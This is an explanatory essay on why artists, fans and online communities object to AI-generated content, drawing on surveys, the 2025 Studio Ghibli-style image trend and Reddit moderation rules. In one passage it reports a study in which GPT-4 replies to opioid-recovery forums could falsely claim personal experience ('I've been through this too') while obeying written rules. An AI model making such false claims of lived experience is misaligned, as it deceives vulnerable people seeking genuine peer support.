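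The larger survey of visual artists suggests that many of them reject AI text tools as well as image generators. Of the artists surveyed, 99% disliked generative AI, 85% never used any kind of it in their work, and 88% never used image generators. A few used text tools for jobs such as finding marketing keywords, but at most about 3% used AI only for text. If these artists objected only to the tools that compete with them, many more would probably use a chatbot for emails and invoices. However, whether someone uses a tool is only a rough guide to their opinion of it.

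People may also fail to see how AI could affect their own work. Of the 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, 16 said that AI was replacing freelance work, but 11 of those 16 thought it was mainly replacing someone else. Five pointed to less skilled workers, three to basic tasks and three to other trades. One web developer thought AI had been very bad for graphic design and content writing, but said that web work was still in high demand. The same pattern appeared before generative AI became popular. In a survey of 1,600 readers of the news site Quartz, reported by Route Fifty (2017), 90% thought that up to half of all jobs would be lost to automation within five years, but 91% saw no risk to their own.

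### Objections from people with no income at risk

Political scientists have long found that self-interest is a poor guide to people's opinions. In *Self-Interest vs. Symbolic Politics in Policy Attitudes and Presidential Voting*, Sears, Lau and colleagues (1980) studied American voters' opinions on unemployment, health insurance, law and order, and busing children to schools outside their neighbourhood. Measures of self-interest had very little effect on these opinions. Long-standing attitudes, such as being liberal or conservative, mattered more. Unemployed people were not much more likely than others to support government help with jobs.

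ProSocial World's *We like to think people vote against their self-interest* presents the case against this conclusion from the book *The Hidden Agenda of the Political Mind*, which calls self-interest a "major determinant" of opinion, though not the only one. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an interest. Someone with a secure job today may still worry about a child who wants to be an illustrator, and a survey limited to current employment would miss that worry.

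Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, ran an experiment to test their expectation that people would favour regulation more strongly when the jobs at risk were like their own. Some participants read that technology would affect routine jobs, and others read about office jobs that depend on thinking. The average effects were modest, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly and as expected. Perhaps people need to understand a threat before it can change their opinion. An experienced illustrator can see at once which commissions an image generator could replace, while an office worker who reads a short news item may not connect it with their own job.

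Concern for other people also matters. In an experiment by Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), people who had used generative AI felt no more at risk themselves but became more supportive of progressive social policies.

Many people who object to AI content don't earn money from the kind of work it competes with. Most video game players don't make games for a living, yet committed players are among the harshest critics of AI art in games. Most artists who create original characters do it for pleasure, but many of their online communities forbid AI pictures while tolerating AI text. These artists may still have a personal stake, because a drawing style can take years to develop and an artist can lose control over it when a stranger uses a model to imitate it, even if neither of them ever sells a picture.

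In the survey of professional visual artists, 99% disliked AI, but only 54% reported that it had reduced their income. At least about 45% of the sample therefore disliked AI without reporting a loss. Some of them surely feared losing income later, so money may still have mattered to them.

People can also accept AI when they have a great deal at stake. Of the 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, 13 both used generative AI in their work and believed it was replacing freelance work. Most of the 30 were students, and 18 supported their families partly or entirely. Some of the visual artists, by contrast, could choose clients who shared their dislike of AI. A freelancer who needs the next job may dislike AI just as much but can't afford to refuse to use it.

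## Use of artists' work without their consent

An illustrator may object to a generated picture of an owl because the developer trained the model on artists' pictures without asking them. The illustrator may still object if the feathers are perfect, the picture is labeled as AI-generated and nobody lost a commission to it, because the objection is to how the model was made.

Most viewers can't tell whether an AI-generated image relied on artists' work used without their consent. A trained eye can spot a badly drawn wing in a picture of an owl, but nothing in the picture shows which images the model was trained on, and many developers keep their training data secret. Artists with online portfolios have more reason than most members of a joke forum to wonder whether their work was used. But they usually can't find out either, so they can't refuse or ask for payment.

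Learning how an image generator was trained can change someone's mind about it, even though its pictures stay the same. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* describes an illustrator who tried two image generators while they were still in testing, then stopped using them after learning that the companies used artists' work without permission. Another stopped using all Adobe software because they feared Adobe would train AI on clients' work.

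The objection dates from the first popular image generators. Ali and Breazeal (2023), in *Studying Artist Sentiments around AI-generated Artwork*, interviewed seven artists and analysed 2,411 posts and comments by people who identified as artists. The most common concern was that developers had used artists' work without consent. The search terms included "AI plagiarism" and "Ban AI Art", which would have turned up many such complaints, so the count is a poor measure of how widespread the concern was. The artists also expressed a good deal of enthusiasm, and five of the seven interviewees were impressed by what the tools could do.

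### The survey of 459 artists

*Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 459 artists about AI training, ownership and payment. The researchers recruited some through social media, flyers and artists' groups, and the rest through a commercial survey panel. Fewer than half considered themselves professionals. The artists responded between March and September 2023, when far fewer people had used image generators.

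The artists had mixed opinions of AI art. Of them, 62% agreed that AI models threaten art workers, 45% agreed that AI art models are a positive development for art, and 22% agreed with both statements. But 80% wanted developers to disclose in detail which art and images they train on.

Artists who had used AI to make art wanted developers to disclose their training data almost as much as those who hadn't. By the counts in the paper's appendix, 64% of users and 27% of non-users called AI art models a positive development, but 78% of users and 83% of non-users wanted disclosure. Among professional artists, 59% strongly agreed that developers should disclose this data, compared with 41% of other artists. Professionals may feel more strongly because they have more work online for developers to collect, but the researchers did not ask about this.

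The artists were divided over ownership. Lovato and colleagues asked them to imagine that someone had used an AI model to make a picture recognisably in their style. Of the artists, 41% agreed that the picture should belong to them, 39% that it should belong to the person who used the model, and 27% that it should belong to the model's creators. These were separate questions, so artists could agree with more than one. Evidently, many artists who want to know what a model was trained on do not claim to own everything that looks like their work.

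Of the respondents, 51% did not need compensation. This group includes 18% who would donate their work for training, 5% who said only that they didn't need to profit, and about 29% who set a condition on other people's profits. Most of that 29% objected specifically to profits by for-profit companies. The researchers' report that all 51% cared about who was profiting is therefore too strong. Another 37% chose a fee or a share of the profits, while 9% were uncomfortable with every option.

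Differences between art forms are much less certain. The later article *Understanding artists’ perspectives on generative AI art and transparency, ownership, and fairness* (Lovato, Zimmerman and Karson, 2025) reports that sculptors and craftspeople were much less likely to see AI as a positive development, while photographers and designers were more favorable. But the survey included only seven sculptors and 20 craftspeople, and neither result was statistically reliable. The only reliable result on this question came from five people who called themselves makers. The nine illustrators seemed unusually reluctant to require disclosure, which is hard to reconcile with larger surveys.

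### Newer surveys

Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) reports a survey of nearly 2,000 creative professionals and independent creators in the United States, Britain and Japan. Illustrators and artists were the most likely to strongly agree that AI models should not be trained on artists' work without consent, at 48%, compared with 40% of graphic designers, 39% of photographers and 32% of video professionals.

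Yet illustrators were the least likely of the four groups to see AI as a threat to their profession (17%), and video professionals were the most likely (26%). This suggests that objections about consent are more than a respectable way to express fears about income, because otherwise the most fearful groups should also have been the most concerned about consent. Four groups are too few to be sure, but Adobe also found that people who benefit from the tools object. In the largest cluster of respondents, which Adobe calls the "pragmatic middle", 86% said AI had been positive for their work and 92% opposed training without consent.

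Adobe sells generative AI tools, so it has a commercial interest in how creative workers see them. Its question also makes disagreement awkward, since few people will say that a company should use someone's work "without consent". Some respondents also object to AI for several reasons at once. One person aged 18 to 24 complained that AI steals from creators, looks horrible and harms the environment, and it is hard to tell which complaint came first.

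Some photographers seem to be acting on the concern. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that a survey of about 600 members of Britain's Association of Photographers found a 46% fall in the number of photos publicly visible on members' websites. The association thinks the most likely reason is fear of scraping, the automated collection of material from websites. That is plausible, but the survey also found a fall in commissions, so some members may have had less new work to show.

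Almost half of the British illustrators surveyed by the Association of Illustrators in 2026 said generative AI had taken work from them, according to Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026). The association's survey invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, mentioned unauthorised use of creative work and the need to inform decision-makers, so illustrators with a grievance were probably more likely to respond.

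Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* describes a joint report in which British bodies including the Society of Authors, the Independent Society of Musicians and the actors' union Equity make similar demands. They ask for consent, licensing and proper pay, and present this as a demand for fairness rather than a rejection of technology. Individual members may want more or less than this.

### The Studio Ghibli-style pictures of March 2025

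In late March 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator, and people began using it to redraw their photos in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *Spirited Away* and *My Neighbor Totoro*. *Ghiblified by AI* (Rutecka and Cicha, 2026) traces the trend to Grant Slatton, a software engineer in Seattle who posted a Ghibli-style version of a photo showing him with his wife and dog. The post had about 49.2 million views within a week. Image generators could already imitate the style, and Ali and Breazeal's 2023 paper includes Ghibli-style characters made with Stable Diffusion, but the new tool made it easy to apply the style to a family photo.

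People who made Studio Ghibli-style images with ChatGPT could see them as a tribute. *Inside the history of ChatGPT's viral Studio Ghibli-style images* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) describes a man in Germany who uploaded a photo of his cat. "I really fell in love with the result," he said, and he was thinking of hanging it on the wall. Probably no animator lost a commission because of it. Fans have also long drawn Ghibli characters by hand without asking the studio.

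Many artists were upset because they loved the films just as much. Karla Ortiz, an artist who grew up with Miyazaki's films and is suing other image-generator companies, called the trend exploitation and objected to OpenAI using Ghibli's name, work and reputation to promote its products. In Otaku USA Magazine's *Animators From One Piece and More Respond to OpenAI’s Studio Ghibli AI*, the animator Henry Thurlow wondered what people thought they were achieving beyond "offending & upsetting the original artists", whom they presumably admired.

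Ortiz's complaint about promotion has some support. Song (2025), in *Studio Ghibli stays silent on AI-generated art controversy*, reports that ChatGPT's daily users in South Korea rose 57%, from about 800,000 on 1 March to 1.25 million on 27 March. Not all the new users came for Ghibli pictures, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, encouraged the trend by making a Ghibli-style portrait his profile picture. Hand-drawn fan art, by contrast, takes hours to make and seldom advertises someone else's product.

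OpenAI had a rule against imitating living artists, but it allowed "broader studio styles". That distinction is difficult to apply to Studio Ghibli, because many people think of the studio's style as that of its co-founder Hayao Miyazaki, a living artist.

Artists also lose control over what their style is used for. Miyazaki's films are known for their gentleness, but during the trend for Ghibli-style AI images, the White House posted one of a migrant being detained. Benton, Choi and Luo (2025) mention the picture in *An insult to life itself*, their analysis of about 129,000 social media posts about "Ghibli AI". Joy was the most common emotion in the posts, but negative posts outnumbered positive ones by about six to one (the paper gives seven to one, but its figure of 514.3% more negative posts equals a ratio of 6.1 to one).

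The software that classified the posts can mistake jokes and sarcasm for sincere feeling. Someone sharing a picture of a cat may also never write "Ghibli AI", while someone arguing about the trend almost has to. The six-to-one ratio therefore probably exaggerates how many people disliked the pictures. The mixture of joy and disapproval is easier to believe, because people were reacting to different things. The cat's owner was responding to a picture of Mali, while Ortiz was responding to a company's actions.

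### The studio's own position

Studio Ghibli took no public position on the pictures at the time. When The Korea Herald asked in early April about the trend and possible legal action, a spokesperson told Song, "We are not making any comments," and added that this applied in Japan and the rest of the world.

During the trend, many people quoted Miyazaki as calling AI art "an insult to life itself". O'Brien and Parvini recount that he said this in 2016 after watching a demonstration of an AI-animated body dragging itself along by its head, which its makers thought might suit a zombie. Miyazaki said it made him think of a disabled friend who struggles to do a high five, and that whoever made such things had no idea what pain is. He also said he would never want to use the technology in his own work, so it is reasonable to guess that he would dislike the trend's images. But his remark was not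 about copying his style or training on his films. *Studio Ghibli vs AI* (2025), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, reports that he had not spoken directly about the new images by mid-April 2025.

The closest thing to an official position came seven months after the trend began, in a letter about a different product. On 27 October, CODA (2025), a Japanese anti-piracy trade association, wrote to OpenAI about Sora 2, a video generator whose output often closely resembled Japanese content. It asked OpenAI not to train on its members' work without permission. It also objected to making rights holders opt out, arguing that Japanese law generally requires prior permission. CODA said it was acting at the request of its member companies, which include Studio Ghibli, according to GamesRadar+'s *Japanese content trade group whose membership includes Studio Ghibli*. The letter does not name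 Ghibli, so it does not show whether the studio pushed for these demands.

In March 2026, OpenAI told CODA that it would discontinue Sora 2. CODA's *Receipt of Report from OpenAI Regarding the Termination of the “Sora2” Service* (2026) calls the decision a milestone in the organization's efforts, but gives no evidence that the letter caused it.

### Learning or taking

People who defend training without permission often compare it to human learning. An illustrator learns by looking at thousands of other people's pictures and copying some for practice, and owes nobody a fee for looking. A model also learns general patterns from pictures, such as how feathers go with wings, and usually produces something new. Defenders argue that if a person may study Miyazaki's films and then draw a cat in a similar style, a developer may train a model to do the same.

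The best reply is that artists agreed to let students learn from their work, but not to let developers train AI on it. A student needs years to learn a style, can draw only a limited number of pictures, and may become a colleague from whom others learn. A developer copies an entire portfolio in seconds, trains a model on it and millions of other pictures, and sells access to the model. Many artists had no reason to expect this when they first put their work online. Lovato, Zimmerman and Karson argue that many artists want people to use and share their art, and that the harm lies in violating the values that led artists to share it.

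Opponents argue that training on artists' work amounts to taking it, because the developer copies files that belong to other people and uses them to build a product that would be worth much less without them. CODA says that when a tool's output reproduces or closely resembles specific works, the copying during training may itself infringe copyright.

But it is hard to say exactly what a developer has taken from an artist when the artist's pictures are still where they were and the output doesn't resemble them. Copyright generally does not protect style alone, and for good reason, because a studio that owned soft colours and round faces could also stop human illustrators from using them. Josh Weigensberg, a lawyer quoted by O'Brien and Parvini, accepts the general rule but adds that people sometimes say "style" when they mean specific elements of a work. Someone could freeze a frame of *Spirited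 Away* and find nearly identical elements in a generated picture.

How closely training resembles human learning may matter less than either side assumes. Suppose a company paid a thousand people to study one illustrator's portfolio and sell pictures in her style for a dollar each. Many people would still think the company had treated her badly, even though the workers had all learned in the ordinary human way. The objection is partly about power and money. This fits the survey, where the most popular answer on payment was that for-profit companies should not profit. If copying were the only issue, it would make no difference whether a company or a charity did it.

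### Whether artists' objections persuade the public

People who have no work in a training set usually hear about the problem from someone else. In *Artists or art thieves?*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,035 people in the United States and varied which tweets they saw to test whether such messages affect opinion. Some tweets presented the output of image generators as real art, some described artists' concerns, some expressed artists' outrage, and some offered competing interpretations.

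The researchers found that specific messages can influence people's attitudes to image generators, so it is plausible that some people object because they have heard artists object. But reading tweets in a survey is brief and artificial, and an immediate change in someone's answers may not last. People on social media also see the pictures themselves, often posted by friends who are enjoying them.

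The survey also suggests that hearing about the problem may not be enough to turn people against AI art. People who followed technology news or watched science fiction were more likely to support AI art, but also more likely to believe that image generators will take artists' jobs and steal their styles. These correlations across the sample don't prove that the same individuals held both views, though someone can consistently believe that a tool copies artists' styles and also think it is worth having.

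### Licensing and payment

If the only problem is missing permission, people should accept a model trained entirely on work whose owners agreed. *Dream machine* (2026) describes two such models: an image generator that Getty Images trained only on its own licensed library, with royalties for contributors, and Marey, a video model trained on licensed video. It argues that these products disprove the claim that training with consent is impractical.

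Some artists say permission and payment would change their minds about using AI. In *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation*, novice artists linked their willingness to use built-in AI features to both, and wanted to see where the training data came from. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* cites interviews with 20 creative professionals, whose expectations another team summarised as "consent, credit, and compensation".

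Payment is unlikely to satisfy artists who had no choice about the use of their work. According to *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026), creators see consent and control as conditions that developers must meet before discussing payment. Many also do not trust developers to respect their preferences. Artists who suspect that a company will ignore a refusal have little reason to believe its claim that everyone agreed.

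There are also disputes about what counts as consent for models trained on licensed work. Adobe has faced criticism because the training data for its image generator, Firefly, included AI-generated stock pictures. If those pictures came from other companies' models trained on unlicensed art, then Firefly was indirectly trained on the work of artists who never agreed to it.

Payments to artists may also be small. If a developer paid $10 million for 100 million pictures and divided the money equally among the pictures, an illustrator with 500 pictures in the set would receive $50. That might satisfy someone who wanted recognition, but it would hardly make up for the income from a lost client.

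Artists' behaviour gives little evidence of whether licensing helps. Only a few of the artists in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* chose to use image generators, although some of them used Firefly or the AI features in Photoshop. The rest may not have trusted or known about the licensed tools, or may have had other objections. A better test would be an experiment in which only some people see a label saying that the artists whose work trained the model had agreed and been paid.

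Even a successful licensing scheme would leave some objections unresolved. An illustrator could refuse to license her own pictures and still lose a job to a model trained on pictures that other artists had licensed. Licensing also would not make a generated picture take more effort to produce, or give viewers a person whose intentions they could look for.

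## Why some online communities ban AI content and others do not

Members of an online community can object to an AI-generated picture of an owl even if none of them sells pictures and no AI developer has used their work. They may object because it interferes with what they come to the community to do. Pictures that nobody painted detract from a forum for practising watercolour but may do no harm to a forum for jokes about animals.

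Reddit is a good place to compare communities because it hosts hundreds of thousands of forums, called subreddits, on one site. Volunteer moderators write rules for each forum in addition to Reddit's own. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2023) draws on interviews in summer 2023 with 15 of these moderators, chosen because their forums restrict AI content. The interviews therefore help explain bans but cannot show how many moderators favour them.

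### What members come to do

A moderator of r/itookapicture, a photography forum, said that keeping out AI-generated images was a top priority, as was keeping out compositions made by people. Members share photographs and photographic technique there, so a picture that someone skilfully assembled by hand is as out of place as a generated one.

r/WritingPrompts, where members write stories from suggested ideas to improve their writing, bans every use of AI. One of its moderators said that feeding the idea to ChatGPT takes away the practice, which is the purpose of the forum, and rejected the argument that the ban is like banning a spellchecker. The objection about practice applies even to brilliant generated stories, because posting one would teach a member as little as posting a bad one.

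On r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. A moderator complained that a generated post contains only "ChatGPT's view", which leaves nobody to persuade. Another moderator would accept a post that ChatGPT had improved, as long as enough of it was in the person's own words.

*AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2025) quotes a community rule that lets members post AI-written salsa recipes as long as they make the salsa and post a real photo of it. The community evidently cares much more about whether someone has made the salsa than about who wrote the recipe.

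### Effort as proof of commitment

Readers tend to rate a work lower when they think it took little effort. A long, careful post also used to be decent evidence that its author was serious, because few people will spend an evening writing one just to annoy strangers or advertise something. It is much weaker evidence when anyone can produce a similar post in seconds with AI. A moderator of r/Eldenring, a video game forum, called AI posts "low effort content" and said that such content can discourage members who want to post their own work.

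Moderators can ask for other evidence of commitment. In October 2026, the moderators of r/opensource, a forum for software whose code anyone may reuse, banned projects that use AI, are made by AI or are intended for it. They also required every project to be at least a year old and to have an existing community and roughly three or more contributors, according to *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (Zorz, 2026).

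These things are hard to fake quickly, but the new requirements also exclude people who are clearly committed. One developer had maintained a package for nine years without AI, but the package no longer qualified because nobody else had contributed to it.

### The cost of checking

People posted wrong answers long before ChatGPT, but AI has made such answers much quicker to write without making them much quicker to check. If someone generates a history answer with ten references in one minute, and a moderator needs five minutes to look up each reference, checking them all takes 50 minutes of unpaid work.

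A moderator of r/AskHistorians, where members expect well-researched answers, called AI answers "truthy-seeming" because they often include fake citations, and feared they would undermine trust in the forum. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive, which offers simple explanations, said AI posts were far from the most common thing they removed, but still considered them the most threatening problem, partly because they are hard to detect.

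The effort of checking posts can lead moderators to ban uses of AI that they might otherwise accept. One r/AskHistorians moderator had no objection to an expert writing an answer in German and translating it with ChatGPT, since the knowledge would still be the expert's own. In their new rules, the r/opensource moderators told people who don't speak English to find a different community, because the moderators "cannot distinguish between AI-written and AI-translated" posts.

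Site-wide bans on AI content seem to be rare. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media policies, found only two, at Yelp, where customers review local businesses, and at Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. According to the study, such bans often reflect a platform's values and how it presents itself. Yelp's ban is easy to understand, because a restaurant review is of little use if the reviewer never ate there.

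Stack Overflow belongs to Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer communities on many subjects. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compares changes in 18 of these communities that had banned AI answers by April 2023 with changes in similar communities that had no ban. After a ban, members asked 13% more questions on average, but the share of questions that got an accepted answer within the usual time fell by 3.3%. The number of answers per question didn't change, so contributors must have written more answers in total.

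Both effects appeared only in communities outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Questions increased where AI was less reliable and where members valued conversation. Answers came more slowly where AI was reliable and conversation mattered less. A ban therefore seems to help most when people want human experience or company, and to do the most harm when they just want a correct answer.

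The communities chose whether to ban AI, so those that did may have differed from the others in ways the matching did not account for. The bans also date from ChatGPT's first months, when its answers were less reliable than those of current models. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier study, based largely on Stack Overflow, that found both questions and answers declined after a ban, so the effect on programmers is less certain.

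### Reddit's AI rules

Lloyd and colleagues collected the rules of 99,969 English-language subreddits in November 2024 to find out how common such bans are. They used a language model, checked against human readers, to find rules about AI, and 4,251 subreddits (4.3%) had at least one.

A separate sample of 227,737 subreddits included many with no rules at all. Between July 2023 and November 2024, the number of subreddits in this sample with an AI rule more than doubled, from 1,348 (0.6%) to 2,808 (1.2%). Among the largest 1%, the share rose from 8.4% to 17.1%.

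Of the 4,458 AI rules in the first sample, 55% banned AI content outright, 24% banned it with exceptions, and 18% dealt with disclosure. These categories overlap. The most common stated reasons were low quality (13%), lack of authenticity (12%) and low effort (11%). Only 3% of the rules gave an ethical reason, and one of these cited Hayao Miyazaki's opposition to AI.

That 3% probably understates how many moderators have ethical objections. The shares for all the stated reasons add up to 57%, and one rule can include several reasons, so at least 43% of the rules included none of them. Lloyd and colleagues put copyright and piracy in a separate category, which includes 16% of all AI rules and 26% of those in art forums, where these rules are mainly about crediting artists and posting original work.

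Moderators may also find a rule about low effort easier to enforce than one about ethics. In the earlier interviews, a moderator of a creative forum said they had, "perhaps most importantly", a duty to support artists whose work was used to train AI models without the artists' knowledge.

### Art forums and joke forums

Lloyd and colleagues report that 12.99% of the forums with an AI rule are about art, compared with 2.36% of those with only other rules. The share of art forums that have an AI rule is a different figure, and to find it we have to convert these percentages into numbers of forums.

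About 20% of art forums with rules had one about AI (roughly 552 of 2,811). Art forums made up 12.99% of the 4,251 forums with an AI rule, but only 2.36% of the 95,718 forums that had rules but none about AI.

Humour forums made up a reported 3.32% of forums with an AI rule and 9.75% of those without one, or about 141 and 9,333 forums. About 1.5% of humour forums (141 / 9,474) therefore had an AI rule. Art forums were about 13 times as likely to have one.

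| Topic of forum | With an AI rule | With other rules only | Share with an AI rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 552 | 2,259 | 20% |
| Celebrity | 779 | 3,704 | 17% |
| Entertainment | 976 | 18,196 | 5.1% |
| Games | 199 | 6,672 | 2.9% |
| Hobby | 200 | 7,724 | 2.5% |
| Humour | 141 | 9,333 | 1.5% |
| Support | 107 | 8,595 | 1.2% |
| All forums with rules | 4,251 | 95,718 | 4.3% |

The gap between art and humour is consistent with moderators banning AI where it conflicts with a forum's purpose, but four in five art forums had no AI rule. Forums with an AI rule were also larger, with a median of 5,783 subscribers, compared with 354 for forums that had only other rules. The comparison between topics does not adjust for size, so art forums may have more AI rules partly because they are larger.

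Size may not be the whole explanation, since a community's purpose seems to matter even among very large forums. r/under_the_algorithm's *Does Your Sub-reddit Allow AI-Generated Content?* (2026), a student project at the University of Washington, covered only forums with more than 100,000 members. In May 2026, 706 of these 4,335 forums (16%) had an AI rule. The share was 35.5% for art and writing forums but 4.8% for health forums.

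The 16% is not comparable to the 1.2% from 2024, which included small forums and forums with no rules. The students also found that AI rules had become less common in celebrity and video game forums since 2024. They searched forum wikis and other moderation pages, while Lloyd and colleagues used only the official list of rules, so some of that decline may come from the change in method. The students also contradict themselves about what the rules contain. They write in one caption that outright bans dominated every type of community by 2026, and in another that rules had become more varied.

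### Why celebrity forums resemble art forums

Fans who share photos of an actor or a footballer usually have no craft to practise and no income at risk, yet their forums are nearly as likely as art forums to have an AI rule. Members of both mostly post pictures, and they care where a picture came from. Art forum members want to know that someone made it. Fans, like the wildlife photographers in the owl example, treat a picture as a record of something that happened, so they want to know that the celebrity really stood in front of a camera.

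The wording of the rules supports this explanation. In celebrity forums, 77% of AI rules mention fakes, compared with 16% of AI rules overall. "Fakes" here mostly means heavily edited photos. Moderators often list AI alongside Photoshop, white borders and low resolution. One rule against fakes allows good AI-enhanced photos if the title says "Enhanced", presumably because a sharper photo still shows the same person.

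Celebrity forums also strongly influence the overall figures. Almost half of their AI rules cite authenticity. If each of these forums has about one AI rule, as most forums with AI rules do, celebrity forums account for roughly two thirds of all the rules that cite authenticity. So in most rules that cite it, authenticity probably refers to whether a photo is real rather than whether a member is sincere.

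### Why support forums have few AI rules

Only about 1.2% of support forums have rules about AI, even though people who ask for support care a great deal about sincerity. The rules of r/introverts, for example, emphasise "authentic connections" but don't mention AI.

Lloyd and colleagues suggest that moderators usually write a rule after an incident reveals a disagreement. If everyone in a bereavement group already thinks it is wrong to paste in a chatbot's condolences, the group doesn't need a rule against it. Small, close-knit groups can also rely on informal norms more than large ones.

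Another possibility is that members of support forums receive AI-written replies without noticing, so their forums don't make rules against them. Most readers are poor at recognising AI-written text. At least 57% of AI rules concern images or art, and only about 7% specifically mention text, which is what people in support forums mostly exchange.

Existing rules may not do much to keep out AI content either. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026) tested replies by the AI model GPT-4 against the norms of opioid recovery forums. The replies were most likely to follow explicit rules on conduct, such as respecting people's anonymity. Moderators may need to look for replies that fit a forum's norms only on the surface, according to the study. For example, a model's reply that begins "I've been through this too" is false but may not break any written rule.

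### How much AI content appears in art forums

AI content was rare in art forums when many of them banned it. Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits*, studied 57 art forums up to the end of 2023. They counted pictures that the poster had described as AI-generated or that someone else suspected were. Together these made up 0.49% of image posts in 2022 and 2023.

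The true share could be higher, because the count misses AI pictures that nobody declared or questioned, or lower, because some of the suspicions were surely wrong. Declared AI posts peaked in August 2022, while suspicions began to rise at about that time and stayed high for longer. People may have lost interest in posting AI pictures or stopped admitting to it.

Of the 57 forums, 24 banned AI pictures, 33 didn't mention them, and none explicitly allowed them. Declared AI pictures made up 0.12% of image posts in the forums with bans and 0.07% in the others. The researchers seem to have sorted the forums by their rules at the time of the study, so some bans may have been a response to earlier posts, and the higher share in those forums doesn't mean that bans attract AI pictures.

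Some communities may also have banned AI content as a precaution. On Pixiv, a Japanese art site that accepts labelled AI pictures, research cited by Matatov and colleagues found that AI led to a 50% increase in new works but no matching increase in views or comments. If total views stayed the same, the average work got a third fewer views.

Newcomers made about a quarter of the declared AI posts in forums with bans, but only 7% of all image posts there. In those forums, 8.6% of newcomers whose first picture was declared as AI posted again at least a month later, compared with 23.5% of newcomers in general. In the forums without an AI rule, the two rates were nearly equal, at 17.8% and 18.7%.

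A forum that wants more members may therefore end up with fewer if it bans AI. But about half of the pictures that returning AI users posted were also declared as AI, so moderators of a forum for practising drawing might reasonably feel that they had lost little.

### Communities that require AI or forbid questions about it

Some online communities ban art made without AI. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale*, examined 80 creative subreddits and their rules. Every picture on r/aianimeart must be AI-generated. r/midjourney accepts only pictures made with Midjourney, which excludes both paintings and pictures from other image generators.

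Members of r/aiArt are not allowed to question whether someone used AI to make a picture. Such an accusation could get the accused banned from an illustrators' forum, but on r/aiArt it would be pointless and would probably start the argument about AI art that members joined to avoid. Forums like r/aiArt are uncommon, and only about 1% of the AI rules that Lloyd and colleagues found require the use of AI.

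Liu and colleagues also found rules that set limits, such as one AI picture per member per week. A quota like this would suit the joke forum in the owl example, where the main threat is volume.

Even people who are enthusiastic about AI may not want it to write the posts they read in an online community. The forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI is for people in relationships with AI companions. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) reports that the forum's rules require posts to be at least 95% human-written, except in designated threads. Members can talk to an AI whenever they like, so they presumably visit the forum to hear from people in the same situation.

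On r/RealOrAI, members examine pictures, videos and recordings and try to work out whether AI made them. According to *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026), the forum bans AI-generated text in comments and requires anyone who calls something AI-generated to explain why. The forum uses AI-generated pictures to find out what people can detect together, and AI-generated comments would defeat that purpose.

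### Recognition for contributors

People who answer questions online are rarely paid, but they can earn votes, badges and a reputation, which give them a personal stake in AI content. If anyone can post a fluent answer in seconds, an expert's answer stands out less. Stack Overflow tells users to report suspected AI answers as plagiarism, which suggests it sees posting them partly as taking undeserved credit.

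*The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 217 users of sites such as Stack Exchange, Reddit and the Chinese site Zhihu, and interviewed 11. Interviewees who wrote posts or comments were generally warier of AI than those who mainly read. Experienced contributors worried that AI answers would "flatten" expertise and reduce recognition for good human work. One was proud of a gold badge earned by improving a single answer over several months.

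Readers tended to value speed more than authorship. One said that she sometimes needs an immediate response, which people on a forum can't always give. Contributors and readers differ much as game artists and executives do, except that contributors stand to lose status rather than wages. Some contributors also resented how sites use their work. One felt betrayed that platforms sold content he had written for free.

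The contrast between contributors and readers rests on interviews with only four contributors and six readers. The paper describes one of those readers as completely opposed to AI in one place and as appreciating AI summaries in another. People who dislike AI may also be more likely to become contributors, although the worries about recognition suggest that the role itself affects their views. In the larger survey, more than half of respondents preferred to avoid AI-generated material in posts, so many readers probably share some of the contributors' concerns.

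### What rules cannot show

Moderators write a forum's rules, so the rules don't always reflect members' opinions. One r/opensource moderator disagreed with the rule about language and learned of the changes only from automatic notifications. Many members also objected. *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the moderators promised to revisit the rules after the backlash but had not resolved the matter by 27 October.

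In other communities, the push for a policy has come from members. A moderator of r/museum, a forum for sharing art, told Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman that "it was the users who protested". Most of the moderators they interviewed said they had worked out a position with members. A researcher who reads only the final rule cannot tell whether many members demanded it or one moderator wrote it alone.

Moderators can also doubt a rule they enforce. The only moderator Pang and colleagues interviewed runs a rather formal forum that bans AI content. He once found AI-generated comics that explained difficult concepts in an appealing way, and struggled to decide what to do with them.

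Rules also don't show what moderators actually remove. The r/opensource moderator who announced the ban admitted that there was no "objective" way to apply it and left decisions to the moderators' judgement. But a rule that moderators can't reliably enforce may still change behaviour, because members learn from it what others expect of them.

Members of a community with no AI rule may still disapprove of AI content. Moderators may already remove it under rules against spam or low-effort posts, or they may never have had to deal with it. In the 33 art forums with no AI rule, pictures declared as AI-generated received a lower share of positive votes in early 2023 than a year earlier. Comments that accused people of using AI also became more hostile over time, especially in forums without an explicit rule.

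## How contact with AI changes attitudes

A moderator who votes to ban AI pictures may see AI differently a year later. By then the moderator might have used a chatbot at work, scrolled past hundreds of AI-generated pictures and read several articles about AI and jobs. Any of these could make the moderator's opinion of AI more or less favorable.

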